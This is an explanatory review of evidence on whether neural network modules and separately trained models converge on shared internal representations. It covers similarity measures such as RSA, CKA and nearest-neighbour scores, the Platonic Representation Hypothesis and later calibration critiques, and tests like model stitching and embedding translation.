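# Do interacting neural networks form shared internal abstractions? Evidence from artificial multi-module systems and from brains

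## What counts as a module, a coupling and a shared abstraction

An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units, loosely called neurons, joined by weighted connections. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs suit some task, and the network develops internal patterns of activity that no programmer specified. Many systems contain several networks, or one network with distinct parts, that affect one another while they learn. Brains are organised similarly. Areas of the visual cortex pass signals along a chain, and the regions that process reward exchange signals about success and failure. Researchers in machine learning and neuroscience therefore both ask whether interacting networks come to represent the world in the same way, divide the work, or have similar representations only because they learned from the same data.

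In a simple game, two small networks, a Sender and a Receiver, get the same two photographs, perhaps one of a beaver and one of a bayonet. Only the Sender's input identifies the beaver as the target. The Sender emits one symbol from a vocabulary of 100. The Receiver gets this symbol along with the photographs in random order, and picks one of the photographs. A correct pick earns both networks a reward, which a learning rule uses to adjust their weights. The symbols have no meaning at the start. If the pair learns to play well, it seems natural to suppose that both networks now contain something like a category of beavers.

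Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, ran this game with photographs of 463 kinds of object, from 100 different random starting points. In the 96 runs that succeeded, the arrangement of the pictures inside the Sender matched the arrangement inside the Receiver with a score of 0.98, where 1 is full agreement. But the arrangement did not follow the categories of object. Pictures of the same kind of object were less similar to one another inside the Sender than in its input. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the Sender, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. When the experimenters replaced the photographs with random noise, their best pair still found the target 95 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by guessing.

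So the two networks share something, but apparently not the concept a human observer would have guessed. Describing what they share requires some definitions.

### Modules and couplings

*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) distinguishes structural modularity, which concerns wiring, from functional modularity. The paper uses two sub-networks of 100 neurons each, with dense connections inside each one and a fraction *p* of the possible connections between them. A standard measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the number of connections inside modules with the number expected if the same connections were placed at random. For this design, Q = ½ × (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*), which ranges from 0 when every neuron is connected to every other (*p* = 1) to ½ when the two sub-networks are separate (*p* = 0).

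Functional specialisation concerns what each part can do on its own. In Béna and Goodman's toy networks (*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, 2025), each sub-network received one handwritten digit, and the joint task required only one bit to pass between them, indicating whether the digit was odd or even. Each could therefore have specialised in its own digit. Yet even at Q = 0.35, where about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections exist, the sub-networks could show little or no specialisation. In these networks, structural modularity does not guarantee functional specialisation.

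It is safer to define a module without referring to its job. A module is a network, or part of one, that has denser connections within itself than to the rest of the system, or that has its own separately trained parameters. Specialisation means that modules come to carry different information or serve different tasks, and experiments must determine whether this has happened.

A coupling is any route by which one module's activity or learning affects another's. Modules can share weights, so that an update to one changes both. They can share a loss, the single error score that training tries to reduce. One module can also send the other messages, act on an environment that the other observes, or supply a teaching signal that the other learns from. The Sender and the Receiver are coupled by the symbol and the common reward, but share no weights. A coupling's capacity also matters, because one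 symbol out of 100 carries far less information than a full pattern of activity.

It also matters whether a coupling works through activity or through learning. If module A feeds directly into module B, B's activity will follow A's from moment to moment even if B has learned nothing. A shared reward, by contrast, can make two modules similar only by changing their weights over many trials, and the similarity remains after the coupling is removed.

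### Representation and abstraction

A representation is the pattern of activity that a module produces for an input. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes it as a point in a space with one dimension for each neuron. A module with 500 neurons turns a photograph into a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a set of photographs into a cloud of points. The important property of the cloud is its geometry, meaning which points are close together and which are far apart.

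An abstraction is a representation of one variable that stays the same while irrelevant details change, so that a rule learned in one context works in another. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, use a linear classifier to test for this. The classifier compares a weighted sum of the neurons' activities with a threshold. They train it on some conditions and call its accuracy on conditions left out of training the cross-condition generalisation performance.

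A red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle are enough to show how the test works. The table gives three ways a module might represent these four items. Each number is one neuron's activity.

| Item | Grid | One neuron per item | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Red circle | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Blue square | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0) |
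| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 1) |

A classifier can be trained to tell squares from circles using only the red items. With the grid, it learns the rule "the second neuron is active", which also works for the blue items. In the flipped arrangement, the rule learned on red is wrong for every blue item. With one neuron per item, the rule compares the first neuron with the second, but both are silent for blue items, so the classifier can only guess. A classifier trained on all four items in this last arrangement would still separate squares from circles perfectly. Ordinary decoding, which trains and tests on the same kinds of condition, therefore cannot detect abstraction.

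Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, express the same idea as an angle. Their abstraction score α is the cosine of the angle between the direction from circle to square among the red items and the corresponding direction among the blue items. It is 1 for the grid, 0 for one neuron per item and −1 for the flipped arrangement. They show that, under mild assumptions about noise, a classifier trained on red items makes errors on blue items at a rate of about Φ(−α*d*/2σ), where *d* is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the noise along the classifier's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Abstraction is therefore a matter of degree. If *d* is four times σ, the error rate is about 2 per cent at α = 1, 16 per cent at α = 0.5 and 50 per cent at α = 0.

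Some variables pass this test in brains. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys switched between two sets of rules without any cue, and the hippocampus and both recorded prefrontal areas represented the current set in an abstract format. Such a format can appear with learning. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, the correlation between neurons' responses to context with one pair of colours and with another was −0.15 at first. By the end of learning it was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set of stimuli worked on the other. Two areas of one brain can also differ in their degree of abstraction. *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* compared classifiers across problems with the same structure but different physical layouts. Prefrontal activity mostly followed the stage of the trial, whereas activity in CA1, a part of the hippocampus,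 was tied more strongly to the particular port.

A strict grid also has a drawback, because a linear classifier cannot pick out combinations such as "red square or blue circle", which some tasks require. Bernardi and colleagues show that moderately distorting the grid lets a linear classifier read out such combinations while the representation still passes the abstraction test.

### Measures of likeness

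Two modules are hard to compare neuron by neuron, because a neuron in one has no natural counterpart in the other and the modules may differ in size. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini set out in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), avoids this problem by comparing relations between inputs. The experimenter records each module's activity for the same set of inputs, computes how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs within each module separately, and then correlates the two lists of similarities.

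Suppose the inputs are a dog, a wolf and a teapot. In one module the similarity of dog and wolf is 0.9, of dog and teapot 0.2, and of wolf and teapot 0.1. In the other module the values are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The order is the same in both, so the rank correlation (Spearman's) is exactly 1. This could happen even if one module had ten neurons and the other a thousand, and no neuron in the first behaved like any neuron in the second. Three inputs are weak evidence, though, because two random orderings of three values agree perfectly one time in six. Bouchacourt and Baroni got their score of 0.98 for the Sender and the Receiver by applying the same procedure to 4,610 photographs, which make more than ten million distinct pairs.

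Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares similarity structures but uses the sizes of the similarities, where a rank correlation uses only their order. Let X and Y be tables of the two modules' activities, with one row per input, one column per neuron, and each column's mean subtracted. The linear version that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, recommend is

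$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖ with the subscript F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if one module's cloud of points is a rotated or uniformly enlarged copy of the other's. It falls if some directions have been stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues chose this deliberately. A measure that ignored every invertible linear change would give the same score to any two representations with at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided their patterns are linearly independent, and would then be useless.

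The third common measure, the mutual nearest-neighbour score, compares only close neighbours. It takes each input's *k* nearest neighbours in each module, finds the fraction that appears on both lists, and averages that fraction over all inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means every input has the same neighbours in both modules, a score of 0 means no neighbours are shared, and the score rises to 1 as *k* approaches the size of the whole set, however different the modules are. With 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, chance would give a score of about 0.01.

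These measures can disagree about the same two networks. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks such criteria by strength, where one criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. Agreement on all distances is at the top, and agreement on neighbours is near the bottom. If all the distances in one module change in a nonlinear way that preserves their order, every neighbour list stays the same, but CKA can fall. A statement that two modules are "similar" is therefore incomplete without the name of the measure.

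### Three senses of "shared"

Two modules have an aligned geometry if they place the same inputs in similar relations to one another, whichever neurons they use. They have a common code if one can use the other's activity, either directly or after a simple, usually linear, map. They have the same referent if both represent the same variable in the world. Writers often infer a shared referent from aligned geometry, but this inference is unreliable.

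Suppose a second module contains the same grid with its neurons swapped, so that the first neuron carries shape and the second colour. All distances match, and RSA and CKA both give 1. But a downstream layer that has learned to read colour from the first neuron will receive shape if it is connected to the second module. The modules have aligned geometry but no common code unless something swaps the neurons back. A rotation or reflection can always map one module onto the other when every distance matches exactly, but a linear map may not exist when only the order of the distances matches. For example, three inputs could lie at 0, 1 and 3 on one module's single neuron, and at 0, 1 and 10 on the other's. The rank correlation between the distances is 1, yet no linear rule, even with a constant added, maps the first set exactly onto the second.

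Recorded brain activity shows the need for a map. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization* reports that the patterns for a player's own position on a screen and for the positions of two prey were linear transforms of one another. A classifier trained to tell left from right for the player's own position scored 0.73 on the prey that the player had chosen and 0.32 on the other one. Because 0.32 is well below the chance level of 0.5, the code for the other prey must have run in the opposite direction. These patterns come from one population of neurons, but any module that has to use another's activity faces the same difficulty.

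Model stitching tests directly for a common code. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) describes joining the early layers of one network to the late layers of another with a single learned linear layer (plus a constant), then measuring how well the hybrid performs. If it performs well, the late layers can use what the other network's early layers produce.

Modules can also have a common code without an aligned geometry. Suppose one module places the two colours 1 unit apart and the two shapes 3 units apart, while another places the colours 3 apart and the shapes 1 apart. Rescaling two neurons converts either module into the other exactly, but the rank correlation of their distances is 0.5 and CKA is 0.22. The nearest-neighbour score with one neighbour per item is 0, because the closest item to the red square is the blue square in the first module and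 the red circle in the second. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) identifies a related problem in larger networks, where RSA can make two networks with the same features look arbitrarily different, despite a high linear similarity, if one has many more copies of some features.

Two modules can have matching activity without a shared referent. If both received the same random signal, a linear map could convert one's activity into the other's perfectly, yet neither would represent anything about the images it was shown. The Sender and the Receiver are a less extreme case. They agreed on the use of symbols well enough to win, but for more than 99 per cent of pairs of noise images, the preferred symbol changed when the experimenters swapped which image was the target. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two images rather than naming a fixed property. The experiment rules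 out "beaver" as the shared referent much more firmly than it establishes what the two modules do share, which may be some low-level property of images that nobody has identified.

Conversely, two modules can compute the same variable with different geometries. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) illustrates this with "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two features is present. In a small version of this example, one network has a neuron for "only the first feature" and a neuron for "only the second", while another has a neuron for "both" and a neuron for "neither". Each network can compute the right answer from its two neurons. In the first network, the inputs "both" and "neither" coincide and the two single-feature inputs are farthest apart. The second network reverses this, so the rank correlation between the two networks' pairwise distances is −1.

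*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports experiments with pairs of networks that both computed whether a sum of features was odd or even. Their RSA similarity to each other was lower than the similarity of each to a network that computed only simple linear features. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses the reason in deep linear networks, whose neurons only add up weighted inputs. In these networks, many internal arrangements implement the same function, and RSA scores vary unpredictably among them. The scores reliably reflect shared function only if some further constraint on the solution leaves a single possible geometry.

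Geometry therefore cannot determine what a module's activity refers to. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) distinguishes comparing structures across systems from establishing that a system represents a given feature. To show that a module represents a feature, an experimenter has to vary the feature while other things change, and check whether the module's activity follows it. The red-to-blue test does this, and an experimenter can run it on each module separately. If shape passes in both, the modules share an abstraction of shape in the sense of a common referent, whatever the RSA result.

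### The need for an uncoupled control

Even a convincing similarity between two networks does not show that interaction produced it. Networks that have never exchanged a signal may resemble each other because they share a design, training data or similar tasks. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained separately, from different random starting weights, develop similar dominant directions of activity. Huh and colleagues report similarities even between networks trained only on images and networks trained only on text. Some similarity scores are also above zero for purely statistical reasons.

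An uncoupled control is a comparison with networks that had the same data or inputs but did not interact. Ideally, these networks match the coupled pair in everything else, including architecture, starting conditions and amount of training, so that the difference between the two scores is the effect of the coupling. Methods that find directions of activity that vary together in two populations, such as partial least squares correlation, also need this control, because two populations that respond to the same events will vary together even if they do not interact.

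The RSA score between the Sender and the Receiver was already above zero before training, which Bouchacourt and Baroni attribute to the two networks' similar architecture and initialisation. In the four runs where communication failed, the final score was 0.39, far below the 0.98 of the successful runs. In a harder version, the Sender and Receiver saw different photographs of the same kinds of object. There the 19 successful pairs reached 0.90, and the 81 pairs that failed to communicate reached 0.74. A reader who saw only the 0.90 would probably attribute all of that similarity to successful communication, although most of it was present without it.

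The failed pairs are an imperfect control because they also exchanged symbols and received shared rewards. Pairs trained on the same photographs with no link between them would be better. It would also be useful to compare the Sender from one successful pair with the Receiver from another. If they were as similar as a Sender and Receiver trained together, the similarity would come mostly from the game and its pictures rather than from the exchange between two particular networks.

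## How alike networks become without interacting

The similarity that networks reach without interacting is the baseline for judging the effect of any coupling. This baseline depends on the similarity measure and the inputs, and researchers still disagree about both.

### Separate training on the same data

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether separately trained networks learn the same internal features. They trained one image-recognition design four times on the same photographs, changing only the random starting weights. The four networks reached almost the same accuracy, between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent.

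The experimenters searched for matching neurons by recording every neuron's response to the same test images and correlating each neuron in one network with each neuron in the same layer of another. They then paired the neurons in two ways, one that let several neurons share a best partner and one that allowed each partner only once.

Some neurons had counterparts with correlations close to 1, while the worst-matched neurons had no partner better than about 0.3. One-to-one pairing sometimes did much worse than free pairing. Li and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, one network covered the variation among human faces with six neurons and another with five. Five pairs would match well, but the sixth neuron would be left with an almost unrelated partner. The paper concludes that separately trained networks share low-dimensional subspaces (small sets of directions in the space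 of activity) but use different neurons as axes. If so, one network's code would be readable to another only after a linear map.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The four networks all learned from the same photographs, so their common features might reflect quirks of that collection. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) describes the reasoning that led Huh and colleagues to look at more varied networks. If networks trained on different data also converge, quirks of a dataset are a less likely explanation. Convergence between a network trained only on images and one trained only on text would be even stronger evidence that both have learned structure in the world behind the data.

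Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that networks with different designs, data and objectives converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of objects. In this analogy, images and texts are the shadows.

The main experiment used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. According to Quanta Magazine, Huh gave the pictures to five vision models and the captions to 11 language models, and found that similarity between the two kinds of model rose steadily as the models became more powerful. The measure was the mutual nearest-neighbour score, with 10 neighbours among 1,024 picture–caption pairs. When *Back into Plato's Cave* repeated the measurement with DINOv2, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, and the language model OpenLLaMA,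 the score was 0.135. On average, the two models shared between one and two of their ten neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. This is good evidence of a relationship, but far from a single shared representation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" when they measured similarity with CKA.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) summarises three causes that Huh and colleagues proposed for this convergence. Larger models can implement more functions, so two different designs are more likely to share a good solution. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so networks trained on more tasks have less room to differ. The usual training methods also tend to favour structurally simple solutions. None of these causes requires interaction,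 so uncoupled controls should match the coupled modules in size and range of tasks.

### Scores that rise with network size

Raw similarity scores can increase with network size even when the representations are unrelated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trace this to the networks' width (the number of neurons in a layer) and depth (the number of layers).

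The effect of width follows from a short calculation. Suppose two networks with *d*ₓ and *d*ᵧ neurons produce independent noise for *n* inputs, and every neuron's activity has mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation with its neighbours'. Any neuron in one network then has a true covariance of zero with any neuron in the other. The covariance measured from *n* inputs will still differ from zero by luck, and its expected square is 1/(*n* − 1). Adding this up over all *d*ₓ × *d*ᵧ pairs of neurons gives

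$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

where *C* is the table of measured covariances. Gröger and colleagues call this total the interaction energy. It forms the numerator of CKA, apart from a constant that cancels, so CKA does not fall to zero for unrelated networks.

The inflation can be large. For Gaussian noise, dividing by the expected size of CKA's denominator gives a score of roughly

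$$\sqrt{\frac{r_x}{1+r_x}\cdot\frac{r_y}{1+r_y}},\qquad r_x=\frac{d_x}{n-1},\quad r_y=\frac{d_y}{n-1}$$

With 1,024 inputs, noise alone would produce a CKA of about 0.46 between a vision model 768 neurons wide and a language model 1,024 neurons wide, and about 0.62 if the language model were 8,192 neurons wide. A plot of these scores against model size would look like convergence. Activity in real networks varies mostly along fewer directions, so the inflation is usually smaller.

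Depth matters because nobody knows which layer of a vision model should correspond to which layer of a language model. Researchers therefore tend to compare every pair of layers and report the best score, as they often do when comparing vision models with brains. Two models with 2 layers each offer 4 pairs, while two with 128 layers offer 16,384. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the best of 4 would on average be about 1 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 16,384 about 4 standard deviations above it. More generally, Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum exceeds the mean by no more than a constant times σ√(log *M*), where *M* is the number of pairs and σ describes the spread of the chance scores. When they filled simulated networks with random numbers, the best CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2. Neighbouring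 layers usually have similar scores, which reduces the effective number of comparisons but does not eliminate the inflation of the best score.

Their correction estimates the chance score for each pair of models by shuffling the inputs. With 200 shuffles and a 5 per cent significance level, the procedure is:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of layers, with pictures and captions correctly paired, and keep the highest score, *T*.
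2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture goes with a random one, using the same shuffle for every layer. Recompute all the similarities and keep the highest. Do this 200 times.
3. Sort the 201 highest scores, including *T*, from lowest to highest. The 191st is the threshold τ.
4. Report (*T* − τ)/(1 − τ) as the calibrated score, or 0 if *T* is below τ.

A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes a calibrated score of 0.17, while a perfect score remains 1. Shuffling preserves the size of the models and the shape of their clouds of points, so the threshold includes whatever these contribute to the raw score. If the two representations were unrelated, the calibrated score would be above zero at most 5 per cent of the time. This guarantee depends on the inputs being interchangeable, so a collection with several pictures of each scene, for example, would need a shuffle that respects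 those groups.

Width does not inflate the nearest-neighbour score in the same way, because the score expected by chance does not depend on the number of neurons. Each input has *n* − 1 possible neighbours, so if two networks are unrelated, any one of an input's *k* neighbours in the first has a probability of *k*/(*n* − 1) of also being among its *k* neighbours in the second. The expected score is therefore *k*/(*n* − 1). With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 0.010, or one shared neighbour for every ten inputs. Searching over layers still raises the best score, so the correction for depth remains necessary.

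Gröger and colleagues applied their calibration method to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following Huh and colleagues' protocol, and measured how closely each similarity score tracked the language model's capability. The correlation fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it for linear CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how closely one cloud of points can be rotated onto another. It stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. However, the distances to those neighbours did not match across models, since a version of CKA that responds mainly to close points showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on a common geometry.

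The correction only partly weakens the original hypothesis. Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the nearest-neighbour score, which still shows convergence after calibration. The calibration does remove most of the evidence that the overall arrangement of inputs becomes more alike as models grow. Two models with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours, so the Aristotelian hypothesis is a weaker version of the Platonic one.

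Calibration is also no substitute for an uncoupled control, because two networks that have never interacted can easily have a calibrated score above zero.

### Neighbours, distances and scale

Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers the whole set of inputs and uses the sizes of similarities. Either difference could explain why one trend vanished and the other survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations.

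For this they needed a measure that covers the whole set but ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the points with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 inputs has 1,023 links, and the score is the fraction of links that appear in both models' trees. On the same 204 pairs of models, this score survived calibration and generally rose with model capacity. Its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score was 0.968.

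They then weighted each shared link or neighbour by how closely the two models agreed on its length, after putting both sets of distances on a common scale. The weight is exp(−|log *a* − log *b*|/τ), where *a* and *b* are the two lengths and τ now sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and almost zero at τ = 0.01. At these tolerances the nearest-neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its unweighted value, and the tree score kept about the same shares. Some fall is inevitable because the weights can only reduce a score. It is more informative that both scores also rose less steeply with capability as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues infer that models converge much more on which inputs belong together, locally and globally, than on the distances between them.

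The word "globally" somewhat overstates the result. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest link from the point to any other. Shi and colleagues found that such links make up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models share. The tree score therefore mostly repeats a nearest-neighbour score with one neighbour per input. The models share more of the other links than chance would predict, but no trend with model size has been established.

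Whether the models agree locally is also open to question. Ten neighbours are about 1 per cent of 1,024 inputs, and in a set that small, the picture closest to a given one may have little to do with it. *Back into Plato's Cave* kept the original 1,024 pairs as queries and enlarged the pool in which the models could find neighbours, eventually to 15 million. The score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools, so enlarging the pool does not by itself eliminate agreement.

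The paper uses a photograph of a car to illustrate the problem. In a large pool, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be another car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same model of car in a different pose. Both choices are reasonable, but they differ. Agreement stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the pool. The models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of those categories differently. On this reading, the Aristotelian and Platonic results largely reflect the same coarse agreement.

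The rise in alignment with capability also depends on the number of neighbours compared. With a pool of a million pairs, stronger language models no longer scored clearly higher when ten neighbours were compared, but the trend returned when the number of neighbours was 1 per cent of the pool. In a separate test of 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, recent models were less aligned than the earlier trend would predict from their scores on reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued on the ordinary language-prediction benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used.

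*Back into Plato's Cave* tested whether vision and language models differ only because captions leave out so much of a picture. It used captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Longer captions at first increased agreement between the two kinds of model, but the gain stopped at between 100 and 250 words. Agreement then reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which depends mostly on the largest directions of variation, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by RSA. Within single categories, where only fine distinctions remain, the RSA figure was higher, at 77 to 85 per cent, so the models do not simply agree on coarse distinctions and disagree on fine ones.

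The figures for models of the same kind may matter most for experiments on coupling. Without interacting, two vision models from the same family reached an RSA of about 0.95 on these photographs, and two from different families reached about 0.82. Coupling would have to raise the score above these levels to show an effect.

### A theory of minimal models

Measurements show that networks resemble each other to some extent, but they don't establish whether we should expect this. Cifuentes approaches this question through transducers, which are abstract machines with hidden states that receive actions and emit observations. A transducer's behaviour is the set of probabilities it assigns to each sequence of observations, given each sequence of actions.

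A machine that alternates between emitting 0 and 1 while the action is "continue", and pauses its cycle whenever the action is "stay", needs only two hidden states. A four-state machine can produce exactly the same behaviour, but its states form two pairs. The two states in each pair do the same job, so merging each pair gives the two-state machine. If every machine with a given behaviour could be reduced in this way to the same smallest machine, any two networks that had learned the behaviour using as few states as possible would have the same internal structure.

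This is false for transducers in general, because some behaviours have no unique smallest machine. Earlier work proved uniqueness for two restricted types. In a predictive transducer, the current state, the action and the resulting observation determine the next state. In a linear transducer, states are vectors, and each combination of action and observation changes them by a linear map. Two real networks will never learn exactly the same behaviour, so Cifuentes asks whether uniqueness also holds approximately. It does for linear transducers whose behaviour needs only finitely many dimensions. If a machine's behaviour is close enough to that of a target machine, the machine's smallest version maps onto the target's smallest version with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. Predictive transducers have a similar property under some further assumptions. Unrestricted transducers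 lack even approximate uniqueness, because machines with the same simple behaviour can still differ greatly in structure.

The linear result fits Li and colleagues' finding about subspaces and axes. The smallest linear models are unique only up to an invertible linear change of coordinates, which can stretch some directions and squeeze others. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a common code, but no reason to expect aligned geometry as measured by RSA or CKA.

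Applying it to trained networks assumes that they contain small models of this kind. Cifuentes reports that experiments have partly found predictive structures inside networks but have not yet found the linear ones. The results are also about machines with the same actions and observations, so they apply more directly to two language models than to a language model and a vision model.

### Tests for a common code

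The most direct evidence comes from model stitching, which feeds the output of one network's early layers into the late layers of another. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) treats it as a rigorous test of whether two codes are interchangeable. According to *Back into Plato's Cave*, Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that the early layers of image networks are more interchangeable than the later ones. Merullo and colleagues later showed that a learned linear map could connect vision models to language models without changing either.

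A successful stitch between two networks does not imply that their representations have similar geometry. *Back into Plato's Cave* cites work by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues in which networks agreed in function but their internal representations did not align.

Relative representations, a method from Moschella and colleagues, require no learned map between networks. The experimenter chooses some inputs as anchors and, within each network separately, describes every other input by its similarity to each anchor. In the previous section's example of the dog, the wolf and the teapot, if the dog and the teapot are the anchors, the wolf has the coordinates (0.9, 0.1) in the first module and (0.8, 0.1) in the second. Rotating a module's space leaves these similarities unchanged, so it no longer matters which neurons carry which feature. The method depends on the networks already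 having similar geometry, and the experimenter must know which inputs in the other network correspond to the anchors.

Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* covers seven models of how atoms interact. Researchers used particular arrangements of atoms as anchors to place all seven models in one space, and stitched parts of their representations together. The models differed in design and data but organised atomic environments in very similar ways. This is less surprising than a similar result for pictures and text would be, because all seven models describe the same kind of object.

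Translation is harder when there are no known pairs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating without them. An embedding is the list of numbers a model produces for a piece of text. Each of two embedding models gets an input adapter (*A*₁ or *A*₂), which converts its embeddings into a common format, and an output adapter (*B*₁ or *B*₂), which converts them back. Both models use the same network, *T*, between their adapters. An embedding *x* from the first model is translated to the second as *B*₂(*T*(*A*₁(*x*))).

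Training relies on two main objectives. The first, cycle consistency, requires an embedding translated into the other space and back to return to where it started. A translator could meet this requirement by scrambling everything on the way out and unscrambling it on the way back, so the second objective is adversarial. A second network is trained to tell the two sources apart, while the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable.

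Even together, these pressures cannot guarantee a correct translation. The red and blue squares and circles in the previous section sit at the corners of a square, which has eight symmetries (rotations and reflections that map it onto itself). All eight would satisfy both requirements, but only one would match every item with its counterpart. Unsupervised translation can therefore work only if the clouds of points are irregular in the same way in both models. When it works, it is stronger evidence of aligned geometry than a map learned from known pairs. Quanta Magazine describes translating sentence representations between language models as a practical use of their similarity. Vec2vec translates with learned networks, so it does not by itself establish a common code in the linear sense. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) comes closer to that definition because it uses linear transformations.

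Translation between pictures and text has worked less well. Sarkar (2026), in *On the Spectral Geometry of Cross-Modal Representations*, compared DINOv2 with MiniLM, a small sentence-embedding model, on 1,000 photographs with five captions each. For each model, Sarkar built a graph by linking every item to its 15 nearest neighbours, then computed the graph's eigenvectors. These are patterns of variation across the items, and each has an eigenvalue that describes how fast it changes. The slowest patterns change gradually across the whole graph and may separate broad groups, while faster ones distinguish items that lie close together.

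The two lists of eigenvalues were nearly the same, with a normalised difference of 0.043. Sarkar takes this as a sign that the models capture a similar amount of structure at each scale. He then estimated a functional map, a table that converts patterns in one graph into patterns in the other. If each pattern in the vision model had a single counterpart in the language model, most of the weight in the table would lie on its diagonal, but on average less than 5 per cent did. The models therefore seemed to organise the items differently, even though their eigenvalues were similar.

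The similar spectra are weak evidence of anything shared, because a graph's eigenvalues do not depend on how its items are labeled. Shuffling the captions would destroy the correspondence between pictures and text but leave the difference between the spectra at exactly 0.043. By the standard of Gröger and colleagues' calibration, the observed match is no better than chance. Sarkar also notes that some of the similarity may come from building both graphs in the same way. The low diagonal score is also weak evidence that the graphs differ, because patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues can mix or change places after a small change in the data, which would cause some scatter away from the diagonal even between closely related graphs.

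The practical test was to find the right caption for each picture. The methods used 20, 100 or 500 known pairs as anchors. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose best match was correct. Guessing would give 0.1%.

| Method | 20 anchors | 100 anchors | 500 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional map | 0.9 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| Relative representations | 3.4 | 13.4 | 26.6 |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 2.1 | 12.1 | 55.5 |

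CLIP, a model trained jointly on 400 million pictures and their texts, got 79.5 per cent.

On these figures the functional map is nearly useless. A plain rotation scores much higher with 500 anchors, but this probably overstates how well it matches new pictures, because the anchors appear to come from the same 1,000 pairs that the test scored. A rotation that matched only its own anchors would have scored 2, 10 and 50 per cent, and the actual results are only slightly higher. If the rotation did match all its anchors, it found the right caption for about 11 per cent of the new pictures with 500 anchors, and for about 2 per cent with 100. This is still better than guessing, which suggests that the two models share some structure, but too little for a rotation to translate reliably between them. The study covers one vision model, two text models and a single random choice of anchors, so other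 pairs of models might do better.

### The dispute over inputs

Every result so far depends on the inputs the experimenter chose. Alexei Efros, a co-author of *Back into Plato's Cave*, objects that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contain very similar information by design. He formerly advised three of the four researchers who proposed the Platonic hypothesis. He told Quanta Magazine that most of what people encounter does not translate as easily between media, which is why they visit art museums instead of reading the catalogue. Christopher Wolfram, who studies similarity between language models, said in the same article that a result from one dataset may not hold on a more unusual one.

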